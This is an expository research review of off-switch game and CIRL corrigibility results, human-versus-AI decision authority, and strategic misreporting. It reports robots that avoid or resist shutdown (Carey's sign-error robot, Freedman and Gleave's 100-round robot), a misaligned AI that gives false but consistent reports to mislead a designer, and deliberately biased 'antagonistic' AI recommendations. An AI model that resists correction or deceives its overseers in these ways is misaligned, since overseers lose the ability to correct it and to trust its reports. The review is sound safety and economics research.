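For any robot payoff, deferring beats acting if the actions the human would refuse are bad for the robot on average. Deferring beats switching itself off if the actions the human would allow are good for the robot on average. The robot doesn't need to agree with the human about every action.

Suppose the robot's payoff from the action has a mean of zero, so that acting and switching off are both worth 0 to it. If the two players' payoffs follow a joint normal distribution and the human's also has a mean of zero, deferring to the human is worth about 0.4 × *r* × σ to the robot, where *r* is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the robot's payoff. The robot therefore prefers to defer whenever the correlation is positive, although the gain can be small. With *r* = 0.1 and σ = 1, it is only 0.04.

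This robot defers so readily because it has no general preference for or against acting. If the action is worth *m* to it on average, it defers only when *m* is between about −0.8 × *r* × σ and 0.8 × *r* × σ, where *r* is the correlation. With σ = 1, the limits are ±0.72 for a correlation of 0.9, but only ±0.08 for a correlation of 0.1.

If the payoffs aren't normally distributed, a positive correlation may not be enough to make the robot defer, even when its mean payoff from the action is zero. Suppose the action is worth 10, 1 and −1 to the human in three equally likely cases, and 2, −3 and 1 to the robot. The correlation is about 0.5, mostly because both players do best in the first case. The human would allow the action in the first two cases, which are worth 2 and −3 to the robot, so deferring gives it −1/3 on average. The robot would rather act or switch itself off, either of which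 gives it 0 on average. Deferring helps the robot only if its payoff tends to be higher when the human says yes, and a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that.

### When the human makes mistakes

Deference can also fail when the payoffs are identical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler has little idea when to press an off switch, so the car shouldn't offer one.

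They model a human who is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is:

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |*m*| × (probability of correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises as U rises. A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, but the loss from needless corrections grows with the size of the average payoff.

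Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any distribution of U and any pattern of mistakes. They treat a human who sometimes errs as a rational player whose payoff is sometimes reversed. When it is reversed, the two players have directly opposed payoffs, although the robot is still trying to maximise what the human really values. The robot's choice then depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when:

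P(good) × P(human wrongly refuses) × average gain > P(bad) × P(human rightly refuses) × average loss

In the hotel example, suppose Alice gives the wrong answer equally often whether the hotel is good or bad for her. If the hotel's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, the assistant should book without asking when she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time. If the range is −10 to 90, that threshold falls to just over 1.2 percent. So an assistant that is confident the hotel is good may have a reason to book without asking, even if Alice is nearly always right.

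Neth points out that the robot could also mishear a correct answer. The calculation would be the same if the assistant misheard Alice's yes as no, or her no as yes, more than 1.2 percent of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, however, because a human who answered at random would give the robot no useful information.

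### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared payoff and the rational human.

In one of their examples, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

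| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. This gives an average payoff of 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and defers only with modern code. When the assistant defers, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows the code on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

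Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without lowering the shared payoff if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always deferred when the human saw only the first digit of the version number. When the human saw the whole number, the assistant deferred for only one type of code, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Giving the robot less information, or letting it send a limited message first, can also make it defer less. But if it can report everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best plans.

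These robots bypass the human because doing so raises the human's payoff, whereas the robot with a bias of 0.6 lowers it by 0.25. Garber and colleagues still warn against assuming that avoiding shutdown is harmless here, since a payoff function may leave out some of what the human cares about. If it does, the players don't really share a payoff, and the robot's private information can make the difference between their payoffs harder to notice.

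### Repeated rounds, costly questions and imperfect learning

A shared payoff may also fail to produce deference when the game lasts more than one round. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a robot with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it learns that the action is bad, but it would rather stay on and propose the other one for the remaining 99 rounds. The paper's remedy is to give the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. If the human still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that it has nothing useful left to do.

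Questions can also take up too much of the human's time. If answering took time worth more than 8 units to Alice, the assistant in the first hotel example would do better to book without asking. In the second example, time worth more than 0.5 units would be enough. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. They suggest treating corrigibility, a robot's willingness to accept correction, as a matter of degree.

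Neth questions whether the robot would value the information. The original argument assumes that the robot maximises expected payoff and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Even a robot that maximises expected payoff may have reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. Perfect updating requires more computation than real systems can do, so this doubt is realistic, although Neth's argument doesn't show how often a robot would refuse.

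### Wrong reward models and wrong priors

Designers may also try and fail to give the robot the human's payoff. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that is meant to learn a reward parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is really worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54.

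A faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so teaching it about θ can't change its choice. The human loses 50 from that action when θ is 1, which is half the time. In 5 percent of all cases, therefore, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. Even if the human received 2 in all the other cases, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. Telling the robot to shut down doesn't help, because it calculates that continuing is better.

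If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can first ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot enters the dangerous state. The human then receives 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey doesn't find a satisfactory way to guarantee this.

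The sign error is a case of differing payoffs. The designer intended the robot to share the human's payoff, but the robot acts on a different one. The theorem about deference is still true, but it assumes a shared payoff, so it doesn't apply to this robot.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause similar trouble even if the formula for the reward is correct. In the simple off-switch game, a robot that believes the human is rational never expects to do worse by deferring, whatever it believes about U, so a wrong prior alone isn't enough. But a robot that is wrongly certain an action is good expects to gain nothing by asking, and if it also expects the human to make even occasional mistakes, it will prefer to act. In a comment on the 2022 post, Gleave gives the example of an AI system convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the system concludes that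 they are mistaken about their own tastes.

### When more autonomy can't hurt the human

Some games with different payoffs still guarantee that a robot's wish for more autonomy doesn't harm the human. In the model proposed by Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, the AI system chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can replace an action or shut the system down only when it asks and they are overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if switching from asking to acting in some state makes the AI better off, it can't make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold:

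- **The game is a potential game.** A single function, the potential, tracks both players' incentives. If either player changes only their own policy, their payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does.
- **Being asked has no separate benefit for the human.** The human's payoff is the potential plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. That term must not fall when the AI acts instead of asking.

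Suppose that acting instead of asking raises the AI's payoff by 2. The potential must also rise by 2. The human's payoff changes by the same 2 plus any change in the separate term, which can't fall, so the human gains at least 2. The conditions are strong because they ensure that the human gains at least as much as the AI.

Games with a common payoff always satisfy both conditions. Some games without a common payoff also satisfy them, including a version in which oversight always leads to shutdown. But the biased robot's game is a potential game only when the bias is zero. With a bias of 0.6, acting instead of deferring raises the robot's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the human's by 0.25, so the theorem's conclusion fails.

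Overman and Bayati also give weaker guarantees for payoffs that are close but not equal. If the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than *d*, any extra autonomy that benefits the AI by more than 2*d* also benefits the human. With a bias of 0.6, the largest difference is 0.6, so the guarantee covers only gains above 1.2, and the robot gains just 0.05. The guarantee is most useful when the AI gains a lot from autonomy and the payoffs are nearly equal.

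In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and one as the human overseer, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked 99.4 percent of the time in risky situations and 3.9 percent of the time in safe ones. This shows that two learning systems can coordinate on when to use oversight. But the copies shared a reward, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when payoffs differ. In a smaller grid-world test, the players had different penalties for asking and overseeing, and they still learned to avoid every hazard.

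### Design advice or prediction?

Defenders of the original result read it as a goal for designers, not a prediction of how any given robot will behave. The 2016 paper supports this reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model of many complicated situations, and present their conclusions as considerations for designers. They also note that if the robot has other ways to learn about U, it may prefer to use those before deciding. Gleave writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the researchers who proposed CIRL never believed that it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that an AI system with a settled goal treats human override as a loss, calls the conditions of the off-switch result the "design target" of corrigibility research.

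The theorem can be correct and useful even if many robots don't meet its stated conditions, so the counterexamples don't refute it. Some of the counterexamples also suggest improvements, such as the "wait" reply. The game also gives researchers a common starting point. For example, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether deference carries over to groups of AI agents.

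Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer building a robot for customers whose preferences were unknown. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Design advice should also help designers who can follow only part of it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result requires a robot that already tries to maximise the human's payoff, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. The bias example partly answers this, because a robot with a somewhat different payoff can still defer without making the human worse off. However, the designer can't directly measure the bias, and the margin for error shrinks as the robot learns. Garber and colleagues' examples also show that giving the human more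 of the information the original game assumes they have can reduce deference.

The defence therefore succeeds as an argument against building robots that are overconfident about their objectives, but it gives much less support to relying on a robot's own incentive to defer as the main safeguard. A designer most needs an off switch when the robot's objective or beliefs are faulty, and the same fault may remove the robot's reason to defer.

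## Who should decide when the human and the AI are both imperfect agents

In the off-switch game, the person holding the switch decides according to the payoff the AI is meant to maximize. At work, that person is usually an employee, who may want something different from the employer and may not have looked closely at the case. The employer must then choose whether the employee or the AI should decide, though both are imperfect agents. Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI, because a firm's owners must decide how much to leave to managers who know more than they do.

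### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who hasn't studied the options might pick a terrible one, so the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes if their aims aren't too far apart. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

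In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent each spend effort finding out which projects are good. If the principal hands over formal authority, the agent works harder, because the principal can no longer overrule the agent's choice, but the agent also picks the project the agent likes best. A principal who keeps the right to decide can get some of the same benefit by being too busy to interfere much. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always overload their bosses.

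### A worker, an AI and a principal

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the principal's investigation with one by an AI, which takes no effort. The principal gives authority over the final decision to either the AI or a human worker.

In the basic model, the human is misaligned with the principal. For example, a truck driver may want to go through a friend's town for lunch, or a hiring manager may want to discriminate. The AI has the same payoff as the principal, like the robot in CIRL, and its only flaw is that it sometimes finds nothing.

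Several projects look alike at first. The human's favourite is worth *b* to the human and α*B* to the principal. The principal's favourite is worth *B* to the principal and β*b* to the human. The congruence parameters α and β are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean closer agreement. The other projects are so bad that nobody would choose a project without knowing its payoffs. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both.

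The human learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, at an effort cost of *g*(*e*). The AI learns this with probability *E*, which everyone knows. Whoever lacks the final say can report what they found, and the other then chooses. The average payoffs are:

- **Human authority:** the principal gets *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, and the human gets *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*).
- **AI authority:** the principal gets *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, and the human gets *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*).

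A human with the final say picks their own favourite if they have found it, and otherwise accepts what the AI found. When the AI has the final say, the human's findings matter only if the AI found nothing.

The human adds effort until the cost of a little more, *g*′(*e*), equals what it would gain them:

- **Human authority:** *g*′(*e*) = (1 − β*E*)*b*
- **AI authority:** *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*

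Under AI authority, a human who finds a good project gets to use it only with probability 1 − *E*. Under human authority, they always get to use it, but a human who made no effort would still receive β*b* whenever the AI found something. That fallback is worth less to the human than their own favourite project, so they work at least as hard when they have the final say as when the AI does. A better AI reduces the human's effort in both cases, because it overrules them more often under AI authority and provides a better fallback under human authority.

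### The example in numbers

Suppose the effort cost is *e*²/2, *B* = *b* = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Effort is then 1 − 0.5*E* under human authority and 1 − *E* under AI authority.

| *E* | Effort, human decides | Principal's payoff | Effort, AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
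| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

A free AI whose preferences exactly match the principal's can still leave the principal worse off. If the human had kept working at full effort, giving the final say to an AI with *E* = 0.3 would have raised the principal's payoff from 0.90 to 0.93. But the human works less hard, which lowers the payoff by 0.19, to 0.74.

Human authority is better than AI authority until *E* reaches 0.875. Under AI authority, the principal's payoff is *E* + 0.9(1 − *E*)², which exceeds 0.90 only when *E* is above about 0.89. Under human authority, *E* has to reach 0.9 before the AI is worth having. As *E* rises, a principal free to choose would therefore switch directly from a human with no AI to an AI with the final say. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a similar jump for a different reason. In its model, people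 misjudge AI advice that overlaps heavily with what they already know, and when the overlap is large enough, assisting them is never the best option.

The working paper by Athey and colleagues gives a special-case condition that implies AI authority is better at every *E* in this example. The payoffs above contradict this, and the ratio of the two effort levels in the condition appears to be inverted.

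The example makes the AI look bad partly because the human's favourite is nearly as good for the principal as the principal's own. If α were 0.5, a human alone would be worth only 0.5 to the principal, and adding an AI with *E* = 0.3 and the final say would raise that to 0.545. In general, the AI should decide whenever *E* is at least α, however hard the human would work.

The other is that the human always finds a good project when there is no AI, which leaves the AI nothing to add. Suppose the human's stake *b* is 0.5, so they search half as hard. The principal then gets 0.45 without an AI. With an AI at *E* = 0.3, the principal gets 0.555 if the human decides and 0.52 if the AI does.

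Formal authority also becomes a worse indicator of who is really choosing as the AI improves. An organisation could truthfully say that a human makes every decision, even though at *E* = 0.9 in the table, a human with the final say picks their own project 55 percent of the time and approves the AI's project 40.5 percent of the time.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when an agent will share knowledge that makes the principal better informed. Their answer applies to workers asked to help train an AI. A worker who keeps the final say gains from a better AI because it is a better fallback, but a worker without the final say gains from a slightly better AI only if β is greater than the worker's effort, *e*. At *E* = 0.3, *e* is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so a small improvement in the AI makes the worker without the final say worse off and gives them a reason to withhold what they know. They would gain only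 if their help raised *E* above 0.7.

### When a worse AI pays

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types, according to who should decide and whether the principal gains from a better AI.

| | Better AI pays | Worse AI pays |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decides** | Replacement | Unreliable |
| **Human decides** | Augmentation | Antagonistic |

A replacement AI finds the right project almost every time, so the human's effort hardly matters. An augmentation AI is fairly weak and helps a well-aligned human whose effort doesn't fall much as the AI improves.

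The principal could give an unreliable AI the final say but keep it less capable than it could be, so that the human keeps searching. This never makes sense with the effort cost used above, because the principal's payoff is lowest at middling values of *E*, so the principal wants either the best AI available or none. It can make sense when a small increase in *E* makes the human stop searching altogether. Suppose a search costs the human 0.5 and always succeeds. If the AI has the final say, the human searches only when there is at least a 50% chance that the AI will find nothing. An AI with *E* = 0.4 then gives the principal 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. With *E* = 0.6, the human stops searching and the principal gets 0.6.

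An antagonistic AI is deliberately biased. The human makes the final decision, but the AI sometimes recommends a project that is slightly worse for the principal and much worse for the human. The human therefore works harder to avoid having to rely on the AI.

For example, this can benefit the principal when *b* is 0.5 and *E* is 0.3. With an unbiased AI, the principal's payoff is 0.555. Now suppose that whenever the AI finds something, it recommends a project worth 0.9 to the principal and only 0.05 to the human, rather than the principal's favourite, which would have been worth 0.25 to the human. The human's effort rises from 0.425 to 0.485, and the principal's payoff rises to 0.576. The human's payoff falls from 0.165 to 0.133.

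This is an unattractive way to run a workplace, and the case for it is narrow. In the original example, with *b* = 1, a similarly biased AI gives the principal 0.88, compared with 0.81 for an unbiased AI, but having no AI is better still. The model also assumes that the worker never quits, and workers with other job offers might well leave an employer who gave them a tool designed to annoy them.

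### An AI that may be an enemy

The principal in these examples knows what the AI wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or do harm. The designer makes the final decision but relies on the AI's predictions, and can limit the damage only by choosing what information the AI can use.

The main example is a risky medical treatment that 40 percent of patients need. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. With no further information, the designer treats nobody and gets 0.

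The designer now gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. Only the AI knows how the attribute relates to the treatment. The AI reports what share of each group needs treatment, and the designer treats a group if the reported share is at least half. The designer knows that 40 percent of all patients need treatment and will notice if the reports don't agree with that figure.

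Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment, and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report fits the records. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

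The designer can reduce this risk with an attribute that picks out a smaller group, just under 20 percent of patients. The AI can still get that group treated wrongly, but it can't do the same with everyone else, because it would have to report that at least half of the other 80-odd percent need treatment. That is more than 40 percent of all patients, which contradicts the records.

The table gives the designer's payoffs when the attribute is as informative as it can be.

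| Group the attribute picks out | AI aligned | AI misaligned | Best when the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |

If the AI turns out to be aligned, the middle option gives up half of what the AI could have contributed, and shutting the AI out gives up all of it. Fudenberg and Liang note that giving the AI no information amounts to leaving the decision to a human, which connects their problem to that of Athey and colleagues.

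If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need the treatment, a designer who maximises the average payoff no longer chooses the middle option. They give the AI full scope if it is more likely aligned than not, and none otherwise. A designer whose only rule is to mistreat no more than 10 percent of patients can still use an attribute that picks out 10 percent.

The designer should restrict the AI sooner for some groups of hospital patients than for others. In a subgroup where 65 percent need treatment, the designer should start to hedge once the chance of misalignment passes 12.5 percent. In a subgroup where 52 percent need treatment, full trust is best until that chance reaches about 48 percent, because a hedge would let the AI influence only 4 percent of patients and would lose nearly all of the benefit.

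The designer can do better with some idea of how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The best attributes can then show for certain that a patient needs treatment, but can never lower anyone's probability below about 16 percent. An aligned AI uses them to identify 16 percent of patients, all of whom need treatment, for a payoff of 0.16. A misaligned AI gets just as many patients treated, but 16 percent of them do need it, so the loss is only 0.11. The AI is now worth using until the chance of misalignment reaches about 71 percent. Such attributes are hard to find because the designer has to know the limits of what they can reveal without knowing their actual implications for any patient.

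Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI's payoff is the exact opposite of the designer's, and they leave partial alignment to future work. A system trained on a flawed proxy would rarely be so completely opposed to the designer, so these limits are probably too strict for it. Their designer also decides only once, whereas a hospital that followed up its patients would soon notice that the treatment wasn't helping anyone, although some of the harm would already be done.

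### Do people slacken when the AI is good?

The best-known evidence comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, for which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates by their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so every case had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

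The table gives approximate results for the 32 applications that followed the practice rounds, after adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics. It leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI | Followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

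Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent much less time on each application, but did no better than recruiters with the weaker one. The one-point gap in accuracy between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Most of that advantage came from the more experienced recruiters.

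The result for time is much firmer, but it doesn't fit the theory very well. In the model of Athey and colleagues, people work hardest with no AI. These recruiters spent about as long on an application with the 85 percent AI as with none, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. Perhaps a doubtful recommendation gives people something extra to check. The other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to see more of an application, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

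Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. The better AI was right 85 percent of the time and the recruiters using it only 74 percent, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Collins also points out that the instructions gave different numbers for the two AIs and also said that one had performed "very well" and the other "well", so it is unclear whether the recruiters were reacting to the numbers or the wording.

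Relying too little on AI can be as much of a problem as slacking. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an AI that was right 85 percent of the time made every worker more accurate, and 24.7 percent of them became more accurate than the AI. That share fell to 18.5 percent when workers knew that an HR specialist could see how much they relied on the AI.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured both problems together. Online participants were paid to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50 percent.

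In the second stage, each person worked under several arrangements. Showing people the AI's probability cut the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds and the use of outside sources from 69 to 63 percent. Accuracy still rose from 68.9 to 72.3 percent, so the benefit of the information far outweighed the lost effort. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent. Participants fell short of that mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and correcting this would have added 1.7 percentage points by the paper's estimate.

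The best arrangement, which reached 74.9 percent accuracy, let the AI decide when it was confident and let people decide the remaining cases after seeing the AI's probability. Hiding that probability in those cases made almost no difference. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, also finds larger gains when people and AI handle different parts of a task.

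Newer models leave less for people to do. In an update from August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. Sol alone was 86.4 percent accurate. The best division of statements between people and Sol would still give people about 14 percent of them, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83 percent.

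On accuracy alone, then, the case for giving people the final say is getting weaker, at least for tasks like this one. But the AI systems in these experiments weren't trying to mislead anyone. If an AI may have a different objective, an employer also needs people who will notice when something is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Bastani and Cachon, who found that stronger AI can make this vigilance harder to reward through a contract. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 for each error caught. If the AI is wrong in one case out of four, checking a case is worth 25 cents to the reviewer. If it is wrong once in a hundred, checking is worth one cent, and the employer would have to pay $25 per error to keep the incentive at 25 cents.

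## Users who misreport their preferences to a learning system

An AI system that learns what people want depends on what they tell and show it. In CIRL, the shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot well. If the robot has a different payoff, or serves several people who disagree, someone may get a better result by misleading it.

### One user and a small difference in aims

Suppose a hospital patient describes their pain to an AI system, which then sets the dose of a painkiller. The pain *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the patient knows it. The AI wants the dose *a* to equal *t*, but the patient wants a little more, *t* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual dose and the one they want, so the AI's payoff is −(*a* − *t*)² and the patient's is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)².

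The example follows the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender gives a message to a less informed receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message doesn't directly change either party's payoff and nobody can check whether the message is true.

Let *b* be 1/20. If the AI believed every report, a patient with pain of 0.5 would report 0.55 and get the dose they wanted. An AI that expected this would subtract 0.05 from every report, patients would respond by adding 0.1, and so on. No equilibrium exists in which patients reveal their exact pain. A vaguer report can still be believable, because a patient who wants slightly more than the "mild" dose may not want as much as the "moderate" one.

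In equilibrium, the patient reveals only which of several ranges their pain falls in, and the AI gives the dose for the middle of that range. A patient on the boundary *t* between two ranges is indifferent between the two doses, so the dose they want, *t* + *b*, is halfway between them. If the range below the boundary has width *v* and the range above it has width *w*, the halfway point is *t* + (*w* − *v*)/4. Therefore *w* = *v* + 4*b*, so each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it.

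The widths must add up to 1, which limits the number of ranges. With *N* ranges, the extra widths alone add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1). When *b* is 1/20, this is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible:

| Message | Pain | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

"Severe" is the least informative message because patients are tempted to exaggerate. As the bias *b* grows, fewer distinct messages are possible. At *b* = 1/4, messages can't distinguish even two ranges of severity, so the AI learns nothing and gives everyone 0.5.

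For any bias, there is an equilibrium in which the AI ignores the patient. When *b* is 1/20, the AI's average loss is 0.083 in that equilibrium, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. The patient's average loss is always *b*² = 0.0025 higher than the AI's, so both prefer three messages. But a patient who could prove how much pain they were in would lose only 0.0025, so the possibility of lying hurts the patient as well as the AI.

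The AI would do better if its designer made it give whatever dose the patient requested. It would then lose 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.016 in the best equilibrium. Even at *b* = 1/4, it would lose 0.0625, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing. Ignoring the patient is better only when the bias exceeds about 0.29. The designer must make this commitment binding, because an AI that receives a request for 0.55 can infer that the pain is 0.5 and would do better by giving that dose.

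Crawford and Sobel's general theorem covers many other payoffs. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in its proof, but the theorem stands. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the players' interests are exactly opposed, cheap talk leaves neither player better off than if the receiver had ignored it.

### An informed player with the opposite aim

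Actions can reveal more than words, because acting misleadingly usually means giving something up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of CIRL in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their motivating example is computer security, where an attacker knows the reward parameter θ, which describes its goal, and a defender must infer θ while protecting the network. Both see each other's actions, but neither sees the rewards during the game. The attacker may hide its goal, as the Allies did with Operation Fortitude in the Second World War.

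In the simplest example, a thief can go to a museum, where the takings are worth θ, or a gallery, where they are worth 1 − θ. If the guard is in the same place, the thief gets half as much on average. Old records show a thief with θ = 1/3, who preferred the gallery. A guard who trusts those records always protects the gallery. If the thief now has θ = 2/3, they go to the museum in each of two rounds and get a total of 4/3.

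A guard who learns during the game tosses a coin in the first round. The thief goes to the museum and gets 1/2 on average. The guard infers that the thief prefers the museum and protects it in the second round, so the thief gets only 1/3 more, for a total of 5/6.

However, the thief in this example never tries to hide their aim, though they would gain by doing so. Going to the gallery first earns the thief 1/4 on average. The misled guard then protects the gallery while the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. The strategies in the example are therefore not an equilibrium, and a careful guard would have to doubt what the first round seemed to reveal. A thief with θ above 3/4 wouldn't use this feint, because they would lose too much in the first round.

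Solving the full game is harder than solving CIRL. CIRL can be solved by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players, but the players in this game wouldn't follow a joint plan. The defender also can't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, since that requires knowing the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues instead have the defender solve a related game in which it tracks one number for each aim the attacker might have, and it can update these numbers from the attacker's actions alone.

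Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version of their defender on randomly generated networks with 6 to 10 nodes, where the attacker had one of ten possible aims. The attacker earned less against this defender than against one that had inferred an aim from earlier attacks. This was a fairly easy comparison to win, because the other defender was usually preparing for the wrong aim. They suggest that their defender did well because an attacker must eventually stop deceiving and pursue its real aim.

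### Averages and medians

Few users want their assistant to fail, and a more common reason to mislead it is that it also serves other people. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office whose temperature runs from 0 (cool) to 1 (warm), and an AI sets it to the average of their reports. Ann wants 0.2 and Ben wants 0.6. If both are honest, the AI chooses 0.4. If Ben reports 1.0 instead, the average is (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.6, which is what he wants.

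Ann can respond by reporting 0, which brings the temperature down to 0.5. Neither can now gain by changing their report, so this is an equilibrium. Ben is 0.1 closer to the temperature he wants than if both had reported honestly, and Ann is 0.1 further from hers. The AI can no longer tell from their reports what temperature either of them wants.

Now suppose Cara, who wants 0.5, joins them, and the AI uses the median of the three reports. If everyone is honest, it chooses 0.5. Ben gains nothing by reporting 1.0, because the middle report is still Cara's. He could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would make the room cooler. Ann, likewise, could only make it warmer. Cara already has what she wants. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

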